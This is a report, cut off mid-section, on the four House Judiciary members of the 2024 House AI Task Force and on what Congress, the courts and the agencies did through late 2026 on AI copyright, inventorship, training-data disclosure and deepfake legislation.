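# House Judiciary Committee members on the 2024 House AI Task Force, and what the committee did with its report

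## The task force and the Judiciary members who sat on it

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of twelve Republican and twelve Democratic members of the US House of Representatives who studied AI policy during 2024 and published their final report on 17 December. Four of them also sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles legislation on copyright, patents, civil rights and criminal law. They were the Republicans Darrell Issa of California, Ben Cline of Virginia and Laurel Lee of Florida, and the Democrat Ted Lieu of California. The task force could only advise Congress, so turning its advice on the committee's subjects into law fell mainly to the Judiciary Committee in the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025 and ends in January 2027.

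### Creation and mandate

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force on 20 February 2024 and each appointed 12 members. The Office of the Speaker (2024) said the members were chosen to represent the "key committees of jurisdiction", meaning the House committees whose subjects involve AI. The 24 members came from 20 committees. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force, with Lieu as co-chair.

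The task force was split evenly between the parties, unlike most House committees, where the majority party holds more than half the seats and can outvote the minority. Neither party could approve a recommendation alone, which probably explains some of the report's general wording.

The leaders asked for a report with "guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals", prepared in consultation with the standing committees. They gave the task force no bills to consider and no authority to send any to the House floor. Any of its 24 members could still introduce bills based on the report, but they would do so as individual representatives, and their bills would go to the usual committees.

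### The four members on Judiciary

Of the 24 names, only Issa, Cline, Lee and Lieu also appear in the House Judiciary Committee's *Committee on the Judiciary*, an archived list of members in the 118th Congress (2023–2024). Obernolte is not on that list, and the Clerk of the House's *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States* (2025) places him on the Budget, Energy and Commerce, and Science committees.

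All four kept their Judiciary seats in the 119th Congress. The table combines the Clerk's list with two House Judiciary Committee rosters, both titled *Subcommittee Assignments*, one from September 2024 and one for the second session of the 119th Congress. "IP" stands for the subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and the internet, which added "artificial intelligence" to its name in the 119th Congress.

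| Member | Judiciary subcommittees, September 2024 | Judiciary subcommittees, 2026 | Other House committees, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrell Issa (R-California) | IP (chair); antitrust | IP (chair); antitrust | Foreign Affairs; Science |
| Ben Cline (R-Virginia) | Responsiveness to oversight (chair); IP; antitrust | IP; antitrust | Appropriations; Budget; Intelligence |
| Laurel Lee (R-Florida) | IP; crime; responsiveness to oversight | IP; crime | Energy and Commerce; House Administration |
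| Ted Lieu (D-California) | IP; antitrust | IP | Foreign Affairs |

Issa had the most direct authority over the task force's subjects. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives Committee on Judiciary* lists him as chair of the IP subcommittee in the 114th, 115th, 118th and 119th Congresses. He made his money in car alarms, holds some three dozen patents, and has spent much of his time in Congress on patent law. In May 2023, before the task force existed, his subcommittee opened a series of hearings on AI and intellectual property with one on copyright.

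Lieu had the longer legislative record on AI. He studied computer science at Stanford, and when the leaders announced the task force he called himself "a recovering Computer Science major". In January 2023 he introduced a resolution, which he had ChatGPT write, urging Congress to pay attention to AI. That April he backed a bill to keep AI systems from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. In June he proposed a national commission on AI regulation, together with Ken Buck, a Republican then on Judiciary, and Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who later joined him on the task force. Like the task force, the commission would have been a bipartisan body that studied the subject before Congress wrote general rules.

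Cline and Lee were both lawyers, and neither had made AI a signature subject before joining the task force. Cline was a local prosecutor and a state legislator before he entered Congress in 2019. Lee was a federal prosecutor, a state judge, and then Florida's secretary of state, who oversees the state's elections, from 2019 to 2022 (Meszaros, 2026, *Hernando County election results*). She has been in Congress since 2023. Besides the IP subcommittee, she sat on Judiciary's crime subcommittee in both Congresses, and by September 2025 she also sat on Energy and Commerce, the House's other main committee for technology bills.

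All four Judiciary members on the task force sat on the committee's intellectual property subcommittee in both Congresses, and they made up four of its sixteen members in 2026. They were therefore well placed to press the report's advice on copyright and patents within Judiciary. Only Lee sat on the crime subcommittee, and none of the four sat in either Congress on the subcommittee on the Constitution and limited government, which handles civil rights.

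None of the four controlled the full committee's agenda. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chaired Judiciary in both Congresses. The senior Democrat was Jerrold Nadler in the 118th and Jamie Raskin in the 119th. None of these three served on the task force. Issa could call hearings on AI in his own subcommittee, but Jordan decided whether to bring a bill before the full committee. Lieu co-chaired the task force but was in the minority on Judiciary, so he could not schedule any committee business.

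The task force published the report as the joint work of all 24 members. The four who sat on the Judiciary Committee could follow it up there, but their committee seats are not evidence that any one of them was responsible for a particular chapter.

### After the November 2026 election

The group breaks up when the 120th Congress convenes in January 2027. Issa, who was also out of the House from 2019 to 2021, is retiring, as was reported in March 2026 (News Radio 1470, *Republican Rep. Darrell Issa To Retire From Congress*, 2026). Democrat Marni von Wilpert won Issa's redrawn district in November, defeating Republican Jim Desmond (Horton, *How Democrats took over San Diego's congressional delegation*, 2026). With Issa's departure, Judiciary loses the only member who had both served on the task force and run the subcommittee responsible for AI.

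Lee won re-election. Graham (2026), in *Democrats gain two seats in Virginia congressional races, to get to 8-3*, says Cline kept his seat because voters rejected an April referendum on new district lines under which he would have lost it.

Lieu comes out of the election stronger. House Democrats elected him caucus chair unopposed, by acclamation, on 18 November, according to Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026). He takes up the post, the fourth-ranking in the party's House leadership, in January, according to Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026). He would not necessarily have to give up a committee seat, since Pete Aguilar, caucus chair in the 119th Congress, sat on Appropriations throughout.

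Democrats will also hold the majority (KSL, *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority*, 2026), so a Democratic chair will schedule Judiciary's hearings and markups. *Hakeem Jeffries poised to become first Black speaker of the House* (Boggs, 2026) gives 3 January as the expected date of the vote for Speaker. If Jeffries wins, one of the two leaders who commissioned the report will control the House floor, and the task force's co-chair will be in his leadership team. However, the House assigns committee seats afresh in each Congress, so the three returning members will not automatically keep their places on Judiciary.

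### What Judiciary handles and how a committee acts

House Rule X divides legislation among the committees by subject. Judiciary's subjects include the federal courts, patents, copyrights and trademarks, civil liberties, criminal law, immigration and antitrust. The committee splits this work among subcommittees. The House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *Committee on the Judiciary (119th Congress)* still lists the one on the Constitution under an older name, "The Constitution, Civil Rights, and Civil Liberties Subcommittee".

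AI bills that address the same harm can go to different committees. A bill that creates a crime or a right to sue normally goes to Judiciary, while a bill that puts duties on online platforms and has the Federal Trade Commission enforce them goes to Energy and Commerce. The Speaker can also send a bill to two or more committees at once. A recommendation on a Judiciary subject may therefore become law with little work by Judiciary, so a fair account of the committee's record has to separate Judiciary's work from that of Congress as a whole.

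Five steps mark how far a committee has taken a proposal:

1. **Hearing.** Members question witnesses. A hearing gathers evidence and shows interest, but it changes no law and commits nobody to a bill.
2. **Introduction.** One or more members file a bill, and the Speaker refers it to committee. Any member can do this, in the majority or the minority, and most bills go no further.
3. **Markup.** The committee meets to amend the bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House. Of the five steps, this is the one at which the committee takes a position as a body.
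4. **House passage.** Most bills need a simple majority. Under a faster procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows little debate and no floor amendments, a bill needs two-thirds. Leaders sometimes use suspension for a bill that never had a markup.
5. **Law.** The Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or both chambers must override a veto. The Senate has a Judiciary committee of its own (Senate Judiciary), and action there says nothing about what the House committee has done.

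The order of the first two steps can vary. A chair may hold a hearing on a subject before anyone has drafted a bill, as Issa did with AI and copyright in 2023, or on a bill already introduced. A bill that has not become law when a Congress ends expires, whatever stage it has reached, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and start over. In December 2026, all AI bills pending before Judiciary had about a month left to become law.

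### The report as a whole

The task force's report is 253 pages long and has fifteen chapters. Three fall largely within Judiciary's field: intellectual property, content authenticity (telling genuine images, video and audio from synthetic ones), and civil rights and civil liberties. Another covers preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The other eleven cover government use of AI, data privacy, national security, research and standards, education and the workforce, open and closed systems, energy and data centers, small business, agriculture, healthcare, and financial services. No chapter is devoted to law enforcement, though police use of AI is clearly a Judiciary subject.

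The report gives two totals for its recommendations, 85 in the cover letter and 89 in the introduction. The better figure is 85, which matches the number listed individually in the report's overview. Steptoe, a law firm, also gives 85 in its *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), published three days after the report, quotes the introduction's figures of 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. Thirteen of the 85 recommendations are in the three chapters closest to the Judiciary Committee's work: two on intellectual property, six on content authenticity and five on civil rights.

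All the report's chapters share seven principles, and three of them bear on what to expect from Judiciary. The first is that lawmakers should identify whether an AI problem is new or covered by existing law. This is often the main question for Judiciary, because copyright, anti-discrimination and criminal statutes already apply to people who use AI, and the dispute is about whether those statutes are broad enough.

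Another principle favors sectoral regulation, in which the agencies that already oversee a field, such as healthcare or finance, also oversee AI in that field, and Congress creates no general AI regulator. This approach suits those fields better than copyright, because the Copyright Office registers works and advises Congress but does not police infringement. Copyright owners mostly enforce their rights in court, and if judges find that a statute falls short, only Congress can amend it.

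The third principle is incrementalism. The task force wanted Congress to legislate in steps and revisit its choices as the technology changed. In the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, Lieu likewise called the report "only the first step" and hoped it would serve as a starting point. By that standard, Judiciary could follow the advice by advancing a narrow bill on one harm, without passing a comprehensive AI law.

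In February 2024 Obernolte promised a report "detailing the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" to protect consumers and encourage investment. The report released in December was less specific. Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) found that it "largely offers broad principles rather than prescriptive policy solutions", and connected this with Republicans' preference for a hands-off approach. Compliance with such general advice is hard to judge, since a committee can claim to have followed it after a single hearing. It is easier to check whether the committee marked up a bill and whether the bill then passed, because both are on record.

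## Copyright and patents

The intellectual property chapter of the task force's report covers whether developers infringe copyright when they train AI models on protected works, whether people can obtain copyrights and patents for works and inventions they make with AI, and whether developers must disclose what they trained their models on.

The task force advised Congress to be cautious while the courts decided copyright questions about AI training. It recommended clarifying intellectual property laws, regulations and agency activity concerning authorship and inventorship. It also found that creators often cannot tell whether a developer used their work, but it did not recommend a disclosure rule. In *US House report urges caution for AI regulation over IP rights*, Robertson (2024) described lawmakers as wary of strong regulation and said they wanted the responsible agencies to explain their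 positions better.

Judiciary's IP subcommittee, chaired by Issa, held three hearings on AI and intellectual property before the report came out, and the task force cited some of them. At the first, in May 2023, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office defended AI training as fair use, while composers and a photographer asked for consent and payment. The second, in Los Angeles in February 2024, covered people's voices and likenesses. The third, that April, covered inventions and creative works made with AI. None led to a statute before the task force finished its work.

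### Training and fair use

Developers train a generative model by copying huge numbers of texts, images or recordings and using them to adjust the model's internal numbers until it can produce similar material. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their works, so a developer without licenses usually needs a fair use defense. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original work; how much of the work was used; and the effect on the market for it. A use has a better chance under the first factor if it is "transformative", which roughly means it serves a new purpose or adds something new.

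Both sides cite the Google Books case. Google scanned millions of library books without permission, let the public search them, and showed short snippets in the results. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use. AI developers see a close precedent in the ruling, which allowed a commercial company to copy whole books because the purpose was to provide information about them. They argue that a model likewise learns patterns of language, which nobody owns, and seldom reproduces a particular text. They add that nobody could negotiate licenses for billions of works.

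Creators reply that Google's search tool pointed readers to books, while a generative model can produce text that competes with those books. The snippets were too short to replace a book, and Google did not use its scans to write new books. Creators also point out that some AI companies pay for training material. If a licensing market exists, unlicensed training deprives authors of fees, which counts against the developer under the fourth fair use factor.

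No US court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use when the task force published its report. Three federal judges ruled on AI training in the first half of 2025, and their reasoning differed. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to build a rival service. Ross's product was not a generative model, so the ruling offers little guidance on chatbots. Ross appealed, and in November 2025 Thomson Reuters asked the appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Copyhype (2025), a copyright blog.

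In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2025*. Two days after Alsup's June ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, though he thought that training without permission would often be illegal. He thought the authors lost largely because they presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

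The two June rulings differ on what counts as market harm. A model could flood the market with cheap competitors to a novel without ever reproducing it. Alsup thought copyright law doesn't protect authors from such competition, which he compared to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria thought it could defeat a fair-use defense. Many authors could win with better evidence if appeals courts follow Chhabria. Under Alsup's view, a developer that acquires its copies lawfully faces little legal risk unless its model reproduces protected text.

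The Copyright Office took a position between the parties in May 2025, in the third part of its study of copyright and AI. It concluded that various uses of copyrighted works in training are likely to be transformative, but fairness depends on which works a developer used, where it got them, and what controls it placed on the model's output. The Office accepted that a flood of competing works could count as market harm, as Chhabria did a month later. It advised the government to let the licensing market develop for now. President Trump fired the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after it released this part.

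The executive branch has since moved closer to the developers' position. In its March 2026 framework for AI legislation, quoted in Giella (2026), *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, the White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful. It acknowledged that others disagree, supported leaving the matter to the courts, and asked Congress not to do anything that would affect their decision. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in a copyright case in New York. It told the court that the United States has a strong interest in the rejection of any argument that training language models on copyrighted texts is illegal.

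Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy director of the Patent and Trademark Office, objected that the Justice Department had abandoned a more balanced policy and embraced an extreme view of fair use, according to Copyhype (2026). The White House had already declared its view of the law in March, so the brief was not a sudden change. But urging Congress to stay out while the government argues one party's case is not neutral. If Congress follows the advice, judges will hear the administration's view with no competing statement from the legislature.

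### Authorship and inventorship

The task force illustrated the authorship question with "Where That Came From", a 2024 recording by the country singer Randy Travis. A stroke in 2013 had left Travis with very limited speech. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded the song, and the producers used an AI model trained on Travis's old recordings to turn Dupré's voice into Travis's. The Copyright Office registered the recording because people had made the creative choices and used AI as a tool to carry them out.

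In two other cases, the Copyright Office refused to register images made with AI. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the only author of an image. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The artist Jason Allen had a stronger case, since he entered at least 624 prompts to produce a prizewinning image and then edited it. The Office refused his application in 2023 because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim.

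In January 2025, six weeks after the task force's report, the Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its study that prompts alone do not make the user an author, because with the technology then available they did not give enough control over the result. A person can claim copyright in their own work that remains visible in the output, in changes they make to the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated pieces. Courts and the Office have to judge each case on its facts. The Office also concluded that Congress did not need to change existing law.

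In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held in another of Thaler's cases that only a human can be an inventor. The ruling did not settle how much a person must contribute when AI helps. In February 2024 the Patent and Trademark Office addressed that question with a test from the law of joint inventors, which required at least one human to have made a significant contribution to each claim in the patent. A person who merely recognized the value of what an AI system produced would generally not qualify.

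In November 2025 the Patent Office withdrew that guidance. Its replacement treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or software, and applies the joint-inventor test only to inventions with more than one human contributor. A single person working with AI is judged by the traditional test of conception, which requires that the person formed a definite and complete idea of the invention in their own mind. This test may be hard to apply when a chemist asks a model for candidate drugs and the model proposes the one that works, because it is uncertain who conceived the molecule.

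The two agencies and the courts therefore provided most of the clarity the task force wanted, without Judiciary having to pass a bill. This counts as progress on the recommendation, which covered agency activity as well as laws, but Judiciary deserves little credit for it. Agency guidance can also be short-lived, while a statute would bind every director. The Patent Office replaced its own guidance after 21 months, and another director could replace it again.

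### Training-data disclosure and the TRAIN Act

A creator who suspects that a developer copied their work can usually force the company to hand over records only after filing a lawsuit, but needs some factual basis to file one. That basis can be hard to find because many developers do not publish lists of their training data, and a model's output may not show what the model was trained on. The task force recognized this problem but made no recommendation on it.

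The Judiciary Committee already had one possible remedy before it, a bill introduced in April 2024 by Adam Schiff, then a House member on the committee. The bill would have required developers to file with the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data, but it expired at the end of the 118th Congress. In November 2024 Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the first version of the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act, or TRAIN Act, which would leave it to creators to ask whether their works were used.

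Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained an AI model on their work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring the developer to produce records showing whether it used the work. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work, unless the developer proved otherwise. The owner would still have to defeat any fair use defense.

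Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House for the first time in January 2026. Neither had served on the task force. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild endorse it, according to Giella. Dean argued that creators have no way to find out whether companies have trained on their work without permission or payment. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and there is no sign that the committee had marked it up by early December.

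Developers have serious objections to such a rule. Their choice of training data can be a trade secret, and material gathered from the web often has no reliable record of who owns it. If subpoenas were easy to get, people with weak claims could also send thousands of requests. Congress could limit these problems with confidentiality rules or penalties for bad-faith requests. The task force's caution about fair use is a poor reason to reject disclosure altogether, because the TRAIN Act would leave fair use to the courts and help more creators bring their cases there.

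### Issa's hearings and the site-blocking bills

Issa's subcommittee continued to hold hearings on AI in the 119th Congress, but the best-known ones covered trade secrets and international competition in AI, in May 2025, and state AI laws, that September. Authors addressed AI training on copyrighted work in July 2025, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. There the novelist David Baldacci described AI-generated storylines so close to his own that it felt like theft, and the lawyer Maxwell Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of piracy on a historic scale.

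On 30 June 2026 Issa's subcommittee held "A Midlife Crisis? IP and the Internet After 40". The official notice, House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *A Midlife Crisis?* (2026), lists piracy, counterfeiting and abusive digital replicas as subjects, but not AI training. Training still came up, and IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026) reports that Bhamati Viswanathan of Columbia Law School suggested that Congress encourage AI companies to make compensation agreements with creators. But most of the copyright discussion concerned foreign websites that offer pirated films.

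Chris Floyd, of the film company Amblin Entertainment, asked for a law letting courts order such sites blocked. He told members that blocking had cut traffic to the targeted sites by 70% in Portugal and by 25% within a year in Australia. Issa also asked whether the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country, should help enforce blocking. A 2015 Federal Circuit ruling is an obstacle because it held that the commission's power over imported "articles" does not extend to digital transmissions.

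In March 2026 the Supreme Court gave copyright owners a new reason to press for blocking. It held that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' infringement, even though Sony had sent it repeated notices. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* calls the ruling highly flawed. The ruling made it much harder to sue internet providers for damages, whereas a blocking law would require them to act without any finding of fault.

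Issa introduced the American Copyright Protection Act, H.R. 10364, in September 2026. The bill would let a copyright owner ask a federal court to declare a website a "foreign piracy site" and then seek orders telling service providers to block it. It covers internet providers, DNS resolvers (which translate web addresses into numerical ones) and virtual private networks, or VPNs (which route a user's traffic through another server). Van der Sar notes in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that the bill applies to VPN companies with more than 100,000 American users and does not define how they should block access from the United States.

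*Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* (Mullin, 2026), a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that site blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure. The advocacy group Public Knowledge warned that an order against a global DNS resolver could make a site unreachable worldwide, as Van der Sar reported in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*. Issa's 2025 draft had tried to limit wrongful blocking by letting affected site owners claim up to $250,000 from the copyright owner responsible.

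On 24 September Cline, another of the task force's Judiciary members, and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren introduced a rival bill, the DEFEND IP Act. Four senators introduced it in the Senate. The bill merges a Senate draft with a House bill that Lofgren introduced in January 2025. It lets service providers choose how to block sites, according to Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026). It also leaves out VPNs, which Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* identifies as the main difference between the two bills.

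Neither bill had a reported markup by early December 2026, and both expire in January, when Issa leaves Congress. The bills would resolve none of the three questions in the task force's chapter. A blocking order would apply to the companies that connect Americans to a pirate site but would not settle whether an AI developer may train on copyrighted works. The bills show that Issa and Cline wanted stronger copyright enforcement, but they are weak evidence that Judiciary acted on the report.

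### Whether Congress should wait

The rulings of 2025 lend some support to the task force's caution about fair use. Alsup's distinction between training on books and building a library of pirated copies came from a detailed record of what Anthropic had done. A statute written in early 2025 could easily have missed that distinction, and might have set one rule for very different kinds of training. The threat of liability also pushed some companies to pay. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* describes a rise in licensing talks after the Anthropic settlement, and settlements in two music cases that month.

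Creators bear much of the harm from this delay. The same page reported 60 AI copyright lawsuits by November 2025, and Copyright Alliance's *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators* reports that the number had passed 100 by mid-2026. Large publishers and record companies can afford years of litigation, but most individual artists cannot unless they join a class action. Settlements pay the people they cover but set no binding precedent for anyone else. Meanwhile, developers keep training new models, and a work's influence is hard to remove from a model already in use, even if the creator later wins in court.

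These costs are a better reason to set a deadline for waiting than to ban unlicensed training now. The appeals courts may resolve the dispute over market harm, and Congress would then know whether to correct them. Congress has less reason to wait on payment systems. The White House framework suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, much as music rights organizations license songs for many composers. The Judiciary Committee handles both copyright and antitrust, so it could work on such a bill in 2027 without first deciding whether training is fair use.

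## Deepfakes, digital replicas and the labelling of synthetic content

The task force was more willing to see Congress act on deepfakes than on AI training. Its other recommendation on intellectual property was that Congress appropriately counter the growing harm from deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio that look or sound like genuine recordings of real events or people. It suggested that Congress consider giving people nationwide rights over their own identity while protecting lawful speech. The chapter on content authenticity covered synthetic content more broadly.

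The main law Congress has passed on the subject since then is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers nonconsensual intimate images and went through the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Judiciary Committee received the bills on digital replicas (computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness) and on lawsuits over fake sexual images, but neither had a reported markup by early December 2026.

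### Four harms and the law in December 2024

In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with AI vocals imitating Drake and The Weeknd. Universal Music persuaded streaming services to remove it, reportedly by citing a producer's audio tag that Ghostwriter had sampled, not the imitated voices. Copyright protects a song and a particular recording of it, but not a voice. The Copyright Act says that the owner of a recording cannot stop someone from making a new one that merely imitates its sound. Without the sample, Universal could still have sued over the copying of old recordings to train the voice model, but whether such copying is fair use is unsettled.

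State law fills part of this gap. Many states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. In 1988 Bette Midler won an appeal under California law after Ford used a singer who sounded like her in a car commercial. But the states' rules differ, and courts give songs and films more freedom than advertisements. In December 2024 there was no federal right of publicity. Federal trademark law covers false endorsements, but that would not help a singer whose voice is imitated on a record nobody claims they endorsed.

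Since 2022, federal law had let victims sue people who disclosed intimate images of them without consent, but the statute did not expressly mention fabricated images. Child sexual abuse laws already covered many fake images of identifiable children. No general federal crime covered publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent, whether real or fake.

Fraud by impersonation was already illegal. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. An American prosecutor could charge a similar scheme as wire fraud without proving anything about the software. It is harder to catch criminals who work abroad and move the money within hours. The law also had a smaller gap, in that a Federal Trade Commission rule helped the agency recover money from people who impersonated businesses or government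 bodies, but the agency had not finished extending the rule to the impersonation of private individuals.

Federal law covered election deception least. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million and ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices. Those limits do not apply to online videos, and no federal statute specifically banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates. Such a ban is hard to write because the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against election deepfakes, partly because it threatened satire.

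### The advice on content authenticity

The chapter makes six recommendations to Congress, which include addressing demonstrable rather than speculative harms from synthetic content, examining what existing laws cover, and identifying the responsibilities of AI developers, content producers and content distributors. The chapter also recommends ensuring that victims have the tools they need and taking a risk-based approach that combines several authentication methods.

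This advice supports separate laws for separate harms. Fake sexual images had identifiable victims by 2024, many of them schoolgirls, so they easily met the test of demonstrable harm. The effect of deepfakes on how people voted was much less certain. The recommendation on responsibilities leaves open the most difficult question, which is whether the law should punish the person who makes a deepfake, the company whose software made it, or the platform that spreads it. Congress has had to answer that question in every bill on the subject.

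### Provenance, watermarks and detection

Each of the main methods for authenticating content fails in a different way, and the task force found no single best technical solution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier.

Provenance data is a record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it was edited. Under the leading standard, from an industry coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, a camera or editing program signs the record cryptographically. If someone then alters the picture without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. But screenshots do not carry the record, and many platforms strip it from uploaded files. A missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake, since most genuine photographs never had one. A valid signature also cannot rule out that the scene was staged.

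A watermark is part of the content itself. An image generator can change pixel values in a pattern too faint to see, and a language model can favor certain words often enough for a statistical test to detect. Watermarks usually survive a screenshot, but heavy editing or paraphrasing can destroy them. They also work only if the developer adds them, and anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, including someone planning fraud, can often turn the watermark off.

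Detection software doesn't need the forger's cooperation. Developers train it on real and synthetic examples to tell them apart, but it tends to perform worse on material from newer generators. It can also produce mostly false alarms when most content is genuine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of the real images. It will flag 95 fakes and 495 real images, so more than four in five flagged images will be real.

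Labels also help with only some of the harms. They can protect a voter or a bank customer from deception, but they do little for a teenager whose classmates already know that a nude picture of her is fake, or for a singer who loses work to an imitation openly sold as one. Those people need a way to get the material removed or to be paid for it.

Labeling proposals mostly went to committees other than Judiciary. In March 2024 two task force members, the Democrat Anna Eshoo and the Republican Neal Dunn, introduced a House bill to create technical standards and require labels on AI-generated content. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees and expired that winter.

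### TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process.

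The bill went to Energy and Commerce rather than Judiciary, even though it creates crimes, because it places those crimes in the Communications Act and gives the platform rules to the Federal Trade Commission, both of which fall under Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction. That committee approved the House version in April 2025 by 49 votes to 1. The full House passed the Senate's bill later that month by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who had served on the task force, cast one of the two House votes against it.

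The law fits the report's advice well, but the report probably did little to cause it. The Senate had passed an earlier version two weeks before the report came out. House leaders put that version into a year-end spending bill released the same day as the report, then dropped it when the spending deal collapsed.

The act gives victims no new right to sue, but the DEFIANCE Act would. Two task force members lead that bill in the House: Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and Laurel Lee, who is also on Judiciary. It would let victims sue people who knowingly produce, distribute or solicit sexually explicit forgeries of them, or who possess them with intent to distribute, according to *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office. The Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC* (2026) reported that a victim could recover $150,000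 or more.

Christopher Mohr, head of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Issa's subcommittee that federal law already allows civil suits over both real and forged intimate images (*Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr*, 2026). But the 2022 statute he cited was not written with fakes in mind, and a victim should not have to pay for the test case that settles whether it covers forgeries. The DEFIANCE Act would also reach people who make a forgery and never share it, while the 2022 statute applies only to disclosure.

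The Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously twice, in July 2024 and on 13 January 2026. The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* records that the House then held the Senate's bill "at the desk", meaning the Speaker did not refer it to a committee. House leaders could have called a vote at any time without waiting for Judiciary. Judiciary could also have marked up Ocasio-Cortez and Lee's House companion bill, so House leaders and the committee share responsibility for the delay.

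Ocasio-Cortez told the Washington Examiner that the bill ran out of time in 2024. That does not explain why it stalled in 2026, when the House had almost the whole year. In July, according to The Daily Wire's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It*, Politico reported that some Republicans were reluctant to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign. One person working on the bill anonymously gave the same explanation. The explanation is plausible, but people promoting a stalled bill have an interest in blaming its opponents' motives.

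Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, appeared at the Capitol with Ocasio-Cortez and Lee in January. She returned on 17 November, when the bill was still stalled, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If the House does not vote before the Congress ends, the Senate will have to pass the bill a third time.

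### Fraud and elections

In November 2025, Lieu and Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the maximum penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering when the offender uses AI. It would also penalize using AI to impersonate federal officials. Because the bill amends the federal criminal code, it falls under the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction, but the committee is not known to have marked it up.

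Its benefit is likely to be modest. Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a bank, and a longer sentence will not deter a caller overseas who expects never to be caught. Help with tracing payments and working with foreign police would probably do more for victims than raising maximum sentences again. Judiciary's crime subcommittee, on which Lee sits, examined the broader problem of criminals' use of AI at a hearing in July 2025.

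The House Administration Committee, which handles federal elections, has the main responsibility for bills on deceptive election deepfakes. The Senate Rules Committee approved a ban on materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates in May 2024, but the bill died that winter. Lee also sits on House Administration, but her work there would not count as action by Judiciary.

### NO FAKES in the House

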